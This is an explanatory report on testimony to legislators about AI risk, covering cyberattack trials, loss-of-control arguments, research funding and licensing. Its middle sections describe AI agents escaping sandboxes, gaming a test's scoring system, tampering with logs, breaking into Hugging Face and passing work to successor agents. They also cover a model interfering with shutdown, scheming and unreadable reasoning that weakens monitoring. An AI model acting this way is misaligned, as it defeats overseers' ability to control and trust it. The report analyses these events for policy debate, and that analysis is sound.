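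The best controlled trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), found that AI gave individuals only modest help with cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical experience. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

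AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, as it had helped beginners get started in the laboratory trial. Safeguards also made some difference. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

The trial doesn't contradict the evidence from the 2025 campaign. Aguirre and colleagues measured how AI affected people below expert level, using models that newer ones were already overtaking when the study came out in May 2026. The hackers Anthropic detected had built software that let Claude carry out many steps without waiting for human input. So far the clearest danger is that AI lets capable attackers do more, whereas Amodei's biological warning was about AI giving dangerous abilities to people who lacked them.

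Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos made a similar point about industrial systems in September 2026. Liu reported that Gaudette told senators AI was not necessarily inventing new attack methods but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Saving attackers time can do great damage even if every method is old. For example, a gang that has time to attack 50 companies a year and succeeds against 2% of them would break into one. If AI let it attack 500 with the same success rate, it would break into ten.

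Because these attacks use old methods, old defences still work against them. Gaudette gave the example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An attacker's AI system identified the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed the equipment's default passwords.

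## Warnings that AI systems would escape human control

Some witnesses warned of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal nobody gave it and its operators cannot reliably stop it. This differs from most of the attacks legislators heard about, in which a person chose the target and AI did much of the work. In the most extreme version of the warning, loss of control ends in human extinction, so legislators had to decide how seriously to take an argument whose conclusion many people find absurd.

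### 2016: the "Terminator" question

On 24 May 2016 the MP Graham Stringer half apologised before asking witnesses at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee whether AI might get out of control, as Skynet does in *The Terminator*. Rob Buckingham, robotics director at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that was "an awfully long way away" and that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings said it would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to build such an AI from current technology.

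The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks. He told MPs that in several surveys the average AI expert had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. Many people in the room could expect to be alive in 2050, so Jennings must have expected slower progress than the average expert or thought that human-level AI would not be dangerous.

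Cotton-Barratt warned against assuming that it would be easy to make machines act in line with human interests, but he didn't forecast a disaster. He said it might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people believed each. He also said researchers should start early, even though it is usually easier to study a technology once somebody has built it. For most technologies he would have said it was too soon, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large.

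Stringer asked how anyone could verify that a machine was still doing what people intended if it could learn and change its plans. Cotton-Barratt wanted more research on that question. He said people understood the learning process of the program that had just beaten a Go champion, but not how the program thought about the game.

His advice has held up better than the first panel's confidence. Jennings's assertion has not yet been proved false, since some of the lifetimes he was talking about have decades left. But only ten years later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" about events that had already happened.

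### January 2023: the dog, the bear and the treats

In January 2023, the MP Dawn Butler asked Michael Osborne about bias at a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Osborne answered with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that had earned a steak by rescuing a child from the Seine. Rescues then became suspiciously frequent, and people discovered that the dog was pushing children into the river. Osborne said that AI similarly meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want".

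Michael Cohen applied the same idea to superhuman AI, which he said posed a different class of AI risk because "it could kill everyone". A dog trained with treats does what its trainer wants only while the trainer controls the treats. If the dog finds the cupboard where they are kept, it can help itself, and a bear would probably take them by force. Developers train AI in a broadly similar way. Cohen said a system powerful enough to control its own rewards would therefore have reason to seize them, and would then put as much energy as it could into keeping them, leaving none for people.

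He limited this claim to systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. A system that only made predictions wouldn't behave this way, and one that imitated a person would be no more likely than that person to take over the world. The distinction made the danger sound easier to regulate, but developers have since blurred it. They train the leading models first to predict human text, then with rewards for completing tasks, and run them as agents.

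Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said and called the bleak scenario realistic, comparing the threat AI posed to people with the threat people had posed to the dodo. Cohen expected "several years at least" before such a system arrived. He saw a small chance that it would come within five years and some chance that it would take another 60.

### July 2023: Bengio's argument, step by step

Six months later, Yoshua Bengio gave US senators the most carefully reasoned version of the warning. The argument in his written testimony rests on three premises and does not require AI to be conscious or malicious.

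Bengio's first premise was that people cannot fully specify what they want. He compared setting a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. When one company hires another, it can't list every circumstance that might arise, so the contract always has gaps. He noted that legislators have seen citizens and companies follow the letter of a law while subverting its spirit.

The second premise is that a capable system will exploit those gaps. Greater intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because a system could understand what people meant and still follow the literal wording, as a contractor might. Researchers already had small examples. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program that they had rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, and it outscored human players by about 20%.

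Third, being switched off interferes with almost any goal. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being switched off before it finishes its task, and will otherwise succeed. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of success from 80% to 100%. An agent that ranks its options only by their chance of success will therefore disable the switch, whether its task is curing a disease or sorting invoices. Bengio acknowledged that this might sound like science fiction but called it "sound and real computer science".

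He concluded from these premises that fixing mistakes as they appear may not be enough. People tend to close loopholes only after somebody has exploited them, and with a powerful enough system, the first exploitation could do irreparable harm. He thought loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", but admitted he was very uncertain about the most extreme risks.

The first two premises are well supported. The third is weaker, because it depends on how the agent's goal is built. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Stuart Russell and three colleagues studied a machine that is unsure what people want. Let *U* be the value to people of the machine's next action. If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is the average of *U*. If it lets a person switch it off whenever *U* is negative, the expected value is the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower. For an action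 with a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and letting the person use the switch is worth 6. The advantage disappears if the machine is certain about its goal, and shrinks if the person often makes mistakes. Nobody has shown how to build a frontier model that reliably reasons this way.

Russell, who testified beside Bengio, reminded senators that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell's proposals included a mandatory off switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

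Bengio's account of what happens after the third premise is also less well supported. He described a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account, and argued that nobody could guarantee it would be unable to copy itself, earn money or pay people to help it. That is a good reason for caution, but a legislator can't infer from it whether the probability of these outcomes is 30% or one in a million.

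### What the critics told legislators

In September 2023, Yann LeCun told senators that language models couldn't reason or plan. His testimony implied that the danger was remote, since a system that can't plan couldn't plot to escape human control. He had made a more basic objection outside Congress in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. They argued that people have that wish because of evolution, which machines didn't go through.

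Bengio's third premise directly answers the point about evolution, because an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to try to stay switched on if doing so helps it finish its work. They still disagree about whether engineers can correct faults in time. LeCun has compared AI safety to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by improving the design step by step. Bengio feared that people might get only a few chances with superhuman AI. LeCun's comparison is a good one if serious failures start small and visible, but not if people cannot recover from the first one.

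Stephen Metcalfe asked Cohen why people couldn't "just pull the plug". Cohen agreed that they could in 2023, but said a system much smarter than people would presumably avoid raising suspicion while they still had the chance, and might copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and changed the subject. Cohen added that ordinary tests wouldn't help much in deciding whether a system might do something catastrophic.

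Another MP, Aaron Bell, compared the warning to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would destroy the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked more closely at both fears and that only the one about AI still seemed concerning. He could have added that physicists had pointed to cosmic rays, which had been causing more energetic collisions than CERN's for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and that nobody has comparable evidence about machines smarter than people.

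Buckingham complained in 2016 that the subject distracted from more immediate matters, and others made the complaint more strongly after ChatGPT. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported, after an inquiry into language models, that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It considered such a risk almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The three-year period ends in February 2027, and the committee has been right so far.

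Committees have limited time, so time spent on extinction leaves less for wrongful arrests. But the two subjects overlap more than the complaint suggests. Osborne told the story of the dog in answer to a question about bias, and Bengio cited poor recognition of Black people's faces as a current example of a system failing to do what its designers intended. Research on making systems do what people mean could help with both.

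Some critics also suspect the motives of those who give the warning. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Senator Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch. But Amodei's commercial interests don't explain why a doctoral student and a professor in Montreal had reached similar conclusions three years earlier.

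### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

For three years after Bengio's testimony, both sides argued mainly from theory and small experiments. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents. Painter told senators that the company had launched about 10,000 of them. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from one another and from the outside world. Roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

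The break-in was a by-product of the agents' attempt to cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. Liu quoted Painter calling the attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot.

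The agents also developed a hierarchy. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that when the agent that had created the message board was running out of its computing budget, it handed its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources, which assigned jobs to the others. Bengio's third premise was that an AI system would try to survive only as a means to an end. In this variation, an agent arranged for the work to continue without it, so switching off one such agent may not stop the project.

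The number of agents launched is uncertain. On Painter's figure, 7% of them joined the attack, but Axios put the number launched at "tens of thousands", and if it was 30,000, the share was just over 2%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often an agent would do this alone, because the agents could influence one another through the board. The 700 that joined are therefore closer to one case than to 700 independent cases.

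OpenAI said that the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. OpenAI had also asked these agents to hack. These are good reasons not to assume that models sold to the public would behave the same way. But the assignment did not include attacking a real company or deceiving the scoring system.

The outside evidence is also limited. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had requested the analysis but restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

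There were other such incidents. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. In September, Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) covered a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

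### The hearing of 30 September 2026

By then some members of Congress already shared this concern. At a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" (quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*). A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Senator Maria Cantwell raised it at the Senate Commerce Committee and called for the government to lead testing of frontier models.

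Josh Hawley went further and opened an inquiry. In a letter to Sam Altman that Axios obtained (*Scoop*, 2026), he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company's report on the incident left out many important details. Three weeks later he chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*.

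In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". In 2023, by contrast, Cohen had to rely on analogies to dogs and bears.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators about scheming, which *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) defines as a model knowingly deceiving people to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. He said that such concerns had once been confined to thought experiments. He also argued that models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. As evidence of the improvement, he wrote that Claude sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

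That comparison shows only that the models were improving. An exchange between Hobbhahn and Senator Ruben Gallego provided more relevant evidence about the monitoring tools. Developers read models' written reasoning to look for signs of deception. Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was only partly in English and that they couldn't fully understand. Developers could train another model to translate it, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution", since they would then have to trust the translator.

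A model's readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model test questions with hints to the answers. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Still, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on the agents' transcripts and messages, and a similar investigation would be much harder without readable records.

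Kokotajlo gave two more reasons why developers might miss the next incident. Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so their behaviour in tests may soon reveal almost nothing about their behaviour elsewhere. They are also becoming good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He said the agents in July had apparently had some training to behave as intended and had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of it. He also said there had been several rogue groups, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. METR, he said, had been allowed to investigate only one of the groups.

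The main objection from senators, raised by Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, was that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. That is an objection to acting alone and doesn't show that the danger is small. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Cohen had given MPs a more general answer in 2023. He asked them to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone, and argued that no country would race to press it if they all understood what it did. His argument depends on countries agreeing about the danger, which they don't yet.

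### Which warnings came true

| Claim | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Osborne, 2023: AI pursues the goal people state, not the one they mean | Held up |
| Cohen, 2023: a capable AI will try to control its own feedback | Held up |
| Cohen, 2023: an AI with a harmful plan would hide the signs | Held up for cheating; too early to say for a takeover |
| Bengio, 2023: an AI may resist being switched off to achieve its goal | Held up in tests; too early to say outside them |
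| Bengio, 2023: loss of control could emerge in a few years | Held up for unintended goals; too early to say for systems nobody can stop |
| Cohen, 2023: superhuman AI could kill everyone | Too early to say |

Cohen's treat cupboard analogy closely matched what happened. The agents' equivalent of a treat was a score, and they worked on the scoring system instead of the task. Cohen had been talking about superhuman AI, so this behaviour appeared earlier than his argument required. The agents also worked together for days, which weakened LeCun's reason for thinking the danger remote.

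Evidence that AI resists being switched off comes mainly from experiments. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. One possible explanation is that training had rewarded o3 more for finishing tasks than for following instructions, but Bengio's argument implies the same behaviour for much the same reason.

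The July incident meets only half the definition of loss of control. The agents pursued goals that OpenAI hadn't intended, but Hawley complained that the company failed to act firmly, not that it tried to stop them and couldn't. Metcalfe was right that people could still shut the systems down. However, an off switch helps only if people notice a problem, understand it and are willing to interrupt valuable work.

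Nothing in the public record amounts to permanent loss of control, and the attack doesn't show that extinction is likely. To cause extinction, agents would have to survive a determined effort to stop them, obtain computers and money, and overcome governments and armies. Each of these steps is a separate claim. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last, though that is a personal judgment. The incident also gives LeCun's side some support, since a serious failure appeared while people could still study it and try to fix the cause. But training a model against the cheating people can see might only teach it to hide its cheating better.

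### What would count against the warning

Predictions of human extinction are impossible to score fairly. If one came true, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone scoring it can only say that it hasn't happened yet. Hawley's letter mentioned three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. As with rare biological attacks, a few years without the event would hardly distinguish their estimate from an estimate of zero.

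The earlier steps in the argument are easier to test. If people who give the warning treat misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof that a model is hiding something, no result could change their minds. They need to name evidence that a deceptive model couldn't easily fake.

In one such test, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether other teams who don't know the goal can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with four teams, and three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. If teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, it would be strong evidence against the claim that people won't notice until it is too late. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

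Large numbers of uneventful runs would help too, if the agents couldn't tell a test from real work. If 10,000 independent runs produced no unauthorised attack, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. But the July agents' runs weren't independent, because a discovery by one agent could spread to 1,200.

If Bengio is right, incidents should become harder to detect and stop as models improve, unless developers get much better at specifying goals. If LeCun is right, incidents should instead become rarer and smaller, even with more powerful models, because developers will learn from each failure. A few years of complete incident records could show which is happening, but nobody outside the companies has such records. The public first heard that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German website about four months after it happened.

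## Advice on research money and measurement

Witnesses who disagreed about how dangerous AI was still tended to agree that the government should fund more research and track progress better. After three hearings in early 2018, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) reported that witnesses had "universally supported" more money for research and development. Will Hurd, a Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that held the hearings, and Robin Kelly was its senior Democrat. Congress later wrote much of this advice into law but provided far less money than the laws authorized.

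### What the witnesses asked for

In November 2016 Brockman told senators that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. He cited evidence that the best level of spending on basic research would be two to four times the actual one. He also wanted better pay for academics on federal grants and more public contests, and he wanted the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress.

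Moore worried more about universities losing people to industry. He estimated that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profit, which made it hard for universities to compete. If professors left, nobody would train the next generation. He suggested multi-year "star grants" for the top 100 researchers and more fellowships for graduate students. He also wanted a science of AI safety, with test beds, because traditional software verification doesn't fully work on systems that keep learning.

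Both men recommended contests and had good evidence for them. When the Pentagon's DARPA held its first desert race for driverless cars in 2004, no vehicle got further than 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five teams finished a 132-mile course. Brockman's other example was ImageNet, an image recognition contest that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues launched in 2010. A neural network won it in 2012 and set off the AI boom.

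In 2018 Li asked for publicly funded research, AI education from an early age, and more knowledge of AI in all three branches of government. The technology was "too important to be owned by private interests alone", she wrote in *House Science Committee Testimony*. At an April hearing of the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee, Jack Clark of OpenAI called for a "measurement moonshot", a large public effort to track what AI could do and where new threats might come from. He said he could count on two hands the people responsible for the field's recent success.

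Besides better job statistics, Tim Persons's experts wanted the government to encourage organisations to share data. The witnesses at the first of Hurd's hearings, including Oren Etzioni, supported more research money.

Most of these witnesses stood to gain from their own advice, because universities would get the grants and companies could hire the graduates. Brockman and Moore also both endorsed reports that the Obama White House had published a month earlier and that made many of the same proposals, so a later law that matches their testimony may owe more to those reports than to the witnesses.

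### What Congress authorised and what it paid for

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021, as part of a defence act that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and a task force on computing for researchers. It also authorised grants to help universities recruit and keep AI professors, and required NIST, the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks. These provisions closely match what the witnesses wanted, but there is no documented link to the testimony.

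An authorisation permits spending, but an agency gets the money only when Congress passes a separate appropriation, which can be smaller. The 2020 act authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $81 billion over five years for the NSF's work in all fields.

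| National Science Foundation | Authorised | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| AI, fiscal 2024 | $1.0 billion | More than $0.7 billion, by the NSF's own count |
| All fields, fiscal 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All fields, fiscal 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| All fields, fiscal 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |

Over those three years Congress provided a little under two thirds of what it had authorised for the NSF, a shortfall of about $16 billion. The same 2022 law directly appropriated $39 billion for chip factories.

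Stanford University's AI Index put civilian federal spending on AI research at $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023. That was about 1.6 times Brockman's figure for 2015, less than the doubling at the bottom of his range. The two totals cover different programmes, and inflation accounts for part of the increase.

Industry witnesses warned in 2018 that the United States would lose its lead without more public money. Hurd and Kelly supported this warning with a forecast by the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, that China would pass the United States in total research spending by the end of that year if trends continued. But China was still behind in 2019, when it spent $526 billion and the United States spent $656 billion, according to the board's later figures.

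American companies also kept their lead in AI through years of disappointing federal budgets, mostly with private money. That counts against the warning, but not decisively. Clark told the House that the field was relying on discoveries from 10 to 15 years earlier. If he was right about the delay, the effects of thin budgets in the early 2020s won't be clear until the 2030s.

The evidence on Moore's fear about professors is clearer. In 2011, new AI PhDs in North America were about as likely to go to a university as to a company. By 2022, according to the AI Index, 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. These figures show that companies were winning the competition he described, but not that teaching has suffered.

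Two smaller requests fared well. Hurd and Kelly asked the Senate to pass a bill opening non-sensitive government data to the public, and it became law in January 2019. The House had passed the bill before their first hearing, so their witnesses at most helped it become law. They also asked for another grand challenge, and DARPA's contest for AI systems that repair software, which ended in 2025, fits that description.

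Moore's most ambitious proposal aged badly. He wanted a public, machine-readable network of knowledge, with the goal of including "every known concept" from science, business and medicine. In 2023 the NSF and other agencies put $26.7 million into prototypes. By then language models had learned much of the same material from ordinary text, without anyone organising it first.

### Computing for researchers outside the companies

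Three of the 12 members of the 2020 act's task force, Etzioni, Li and Moore, had testified to Congress about AI. In January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give academics and students access to computing power, data and software, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Serving on the task force connected the three witnesses to policy far more directly than their testimony did.

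The NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with computing from federal agencies and donations from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. The donations got it started quickly, but researchers who rely on them may hesitate to criticise the donors.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write the pilot into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, had also included the idea in a broader draft that would override many state AI laws, which could make a popular measure much harder to pass.

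In September the NSF announced an operations centre for the resource. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reported that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin would run it jointly. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) described its purpose as widening access to computing power and other resources.

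### NIST's framework and the American testing centre

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline in the 2020 act. It advises an organisation to make somebody responsible for AI risks, work out what could go wrong in each use, measure those risks and deal with the most serious ones. Nobody has to follow it, although a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a legal defence to companies that do.

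In 2018, Hurd and Kelly named NIST as a likely source of standards for measuring AI safety and wrote that a widely agreed standard should "precede any new regulations". Regulators need a way to tell whether a product is safe, but experts may never widely agree on a standard for a technology that changes every few months, so this advice could justify waiting indefinitely.

Companies can use a framework to measure risk, but Brockman and Clark had wanted the government to do some measuring itself. NIST already did this for facial recognition, but it had no comparable programme for general-purpose models until late 2023, when the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute there. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

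The centre has always been small. Roll Call reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. By Moore's 2016 estimate, one or two expert graduates would add that much to a company's profits. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

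In July, Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) that the centre's director had resigned after three months and that NIST's director would fill in. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

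In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Unpublished tests may still inform officials, but they can't show citizens that their government understands AI or tell them what it has learned, as Clark wanted.

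### Britain's missing commission

In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. They would draw up principles for AI, advise ministers on any limits to set in law and encourage public debate.

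The report's footnotes link the idea to a submission from research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, which had suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The committee also quoted the head of Nesta, an innovation charity, who complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

The committee published the government's reply on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament record. Ministers did not set up the commission. In a written answer the previous December, the government had pointed to work on data governance by the Royal Society and the British Academy. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the reply as a sign that ministers would draw on experts to establish principles.

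Within a year the government had announced three other bodies: an AI Council, an Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* says the AI Council came from a review that the government had commissioned from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti. Under the review's plan, the council would help "coordinate and grow" British AI, a narrower job than the one MPs had proposed. The review and the government's industrial strategy came months before the Lords report, according to a minister's account in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), so the Lords committee can't have been the source.

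In June 2018 the government presented the three bodies as its collective answer on AI, according to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). The AI Council and the ethics centre's advisory board both closed in 2023. In early 2024 the ethics centre became, under a new name, a unit of the science department, which also absorbed the Office for AI. The ethics centre had come closest to the commission MPs wanted, but ministers never gave it the legal independence they had promised.

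Britain's most substantial AI body began later and for a different reason. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its budget, about £66 million a year, has been roughly eight times the American centre's. It has also kept publishing. The trial of AI-assisted cyberattacks it commissioned came out in May 2026.

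The institute is better than the American centre at the testing that Brockman and Clark recommended to Congress. It doesn't do the rest of the job MPs described in 2016, which was to give philosophers, lawyers and the public a forum to work out what principles should govern AI.

### "Publishing everything they discover"

In his 2016 testimony, Brockman wrote that "the industry labs are publishing everything they discover", which no longer seems true. He told senators that losing this openness was the biggest risk. He was talking about basic research. Companies kept the details of their products secret, and he gave the example of DeepMind, which had published how its software learned to play Atari games but not how it applied the same techniques to Google's data centres.

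Brockman also said that companies published because openness attracted good scientists, and because the inventor of a technique was usually the first to deploy it, since it already had the right equipment and staff. The second reason did not hold for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT while Google was still holding back its own chatbot. After that, companies could see that a competitor might profit more from a paper than the company that wrote it.

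OpenAI had begun to retreat from open publication before then. In April 2018 it predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Nine days later Clark suggested to House members that the field might need "new norms around publication". In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

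The sharpest break came in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety. The Washington Post later reported that around the same time Google told its AI researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

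Safety is a good reason to withhold some findings, such as a method that would help someone build a weapon, but a weaker reason to hide a model's size. The timing suggests that competition mattered more, since companies became much more secretive once language models started to earn money. But the models were also becoming more dangerous in those years, so timing alone can't separate the two motives.

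Some companies kept publishing. Meta released several generations of models for anyone to download, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a leading reasoning model and an account of its training. Still, within about seven years Brockman's description was no longer true of the leading American laboratories, including his own. The claim that the loss of openness was the *biggest* risk is too vague to check. In June 2026 Obernolte told colleagues of much the same worry, that advanced research might soon happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

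### Good advice, or advice that cost companies nothing?

The advice in this group that Congress enacted placed no burden on AI companies. Taxpayers funded the grants, the framework was voluntary, and the testing centre could examine an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Companies also hired many of the people that public money trained. Keeping their own research open, however, would have been a burden, and they stopped doing it when that burden grew.

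That explains why few people opposed these proposals, but not why Congress then failed to fund them. A proposal that harms nobody can pass easily and still have nobody fighting for its budget. Chip factories may have done better because particular companies badly wanted the money and could promise jobs in particular districts, while the benefits of basic research are spread thinly and arrive years later.

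Popularity with companies doesn't make the advice wrong. The case for contests was strong in 2016 and remains so. The case for measurement has become stronger, because so many disputes between witnesses depended on facts that nobody had measured. When NIST tested facial recognition in 2019, it gave both sides better evidence than either had brought. If the government had started Brockman's monitoring programme in 2016, Congress might not have had to rely on company witnesses in 2018 and 2023 for figures on the growth of training compute. The claim that the United States needed much more federal research money to stay ahead has the weakest support so far.

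Measurement also put little burden on companies in 2016 because it mostly meant running contests and counting results. Testing a frontier model before its release is a greater burden, because the tester needs access to the company's most valuable property and a bad result can delay the product or embarrass the company. Proposals to make such tests compulsory have therefore met far more resistance than requests to fund them.

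## Advice to license, test and hold developers liable

Short of a ban, licensing is the heaviest burden that witnesses have proposed for AI companies. It would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended licensing to senators in May 2023 but argued against requiring government approval two years later. Licensing has not become law in the United States, Britain, Canada or the European Union. The laws that did pass mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents.

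### The proposals of 2023

At the hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman wanted a federal agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. The agency would also enforce safety standards, such as a rule against models that can copy themselves and escape. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also said that companies should test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results.

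He gave no number for the threshold. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he thought lawmakers could base it on computing power, but that he preferred to base it on capabilities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, his examples were models that can manipulate people or help create new biological agents.

Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so a capability threshold works badly for a licence to train. A developer does know in advance how much computing power it will use, but a compute threshold goes out of date. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Dario Amodei estimated in July 2023, a model that took 10^26 calculations to train in mid-2023 would take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25, by mid-2026, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

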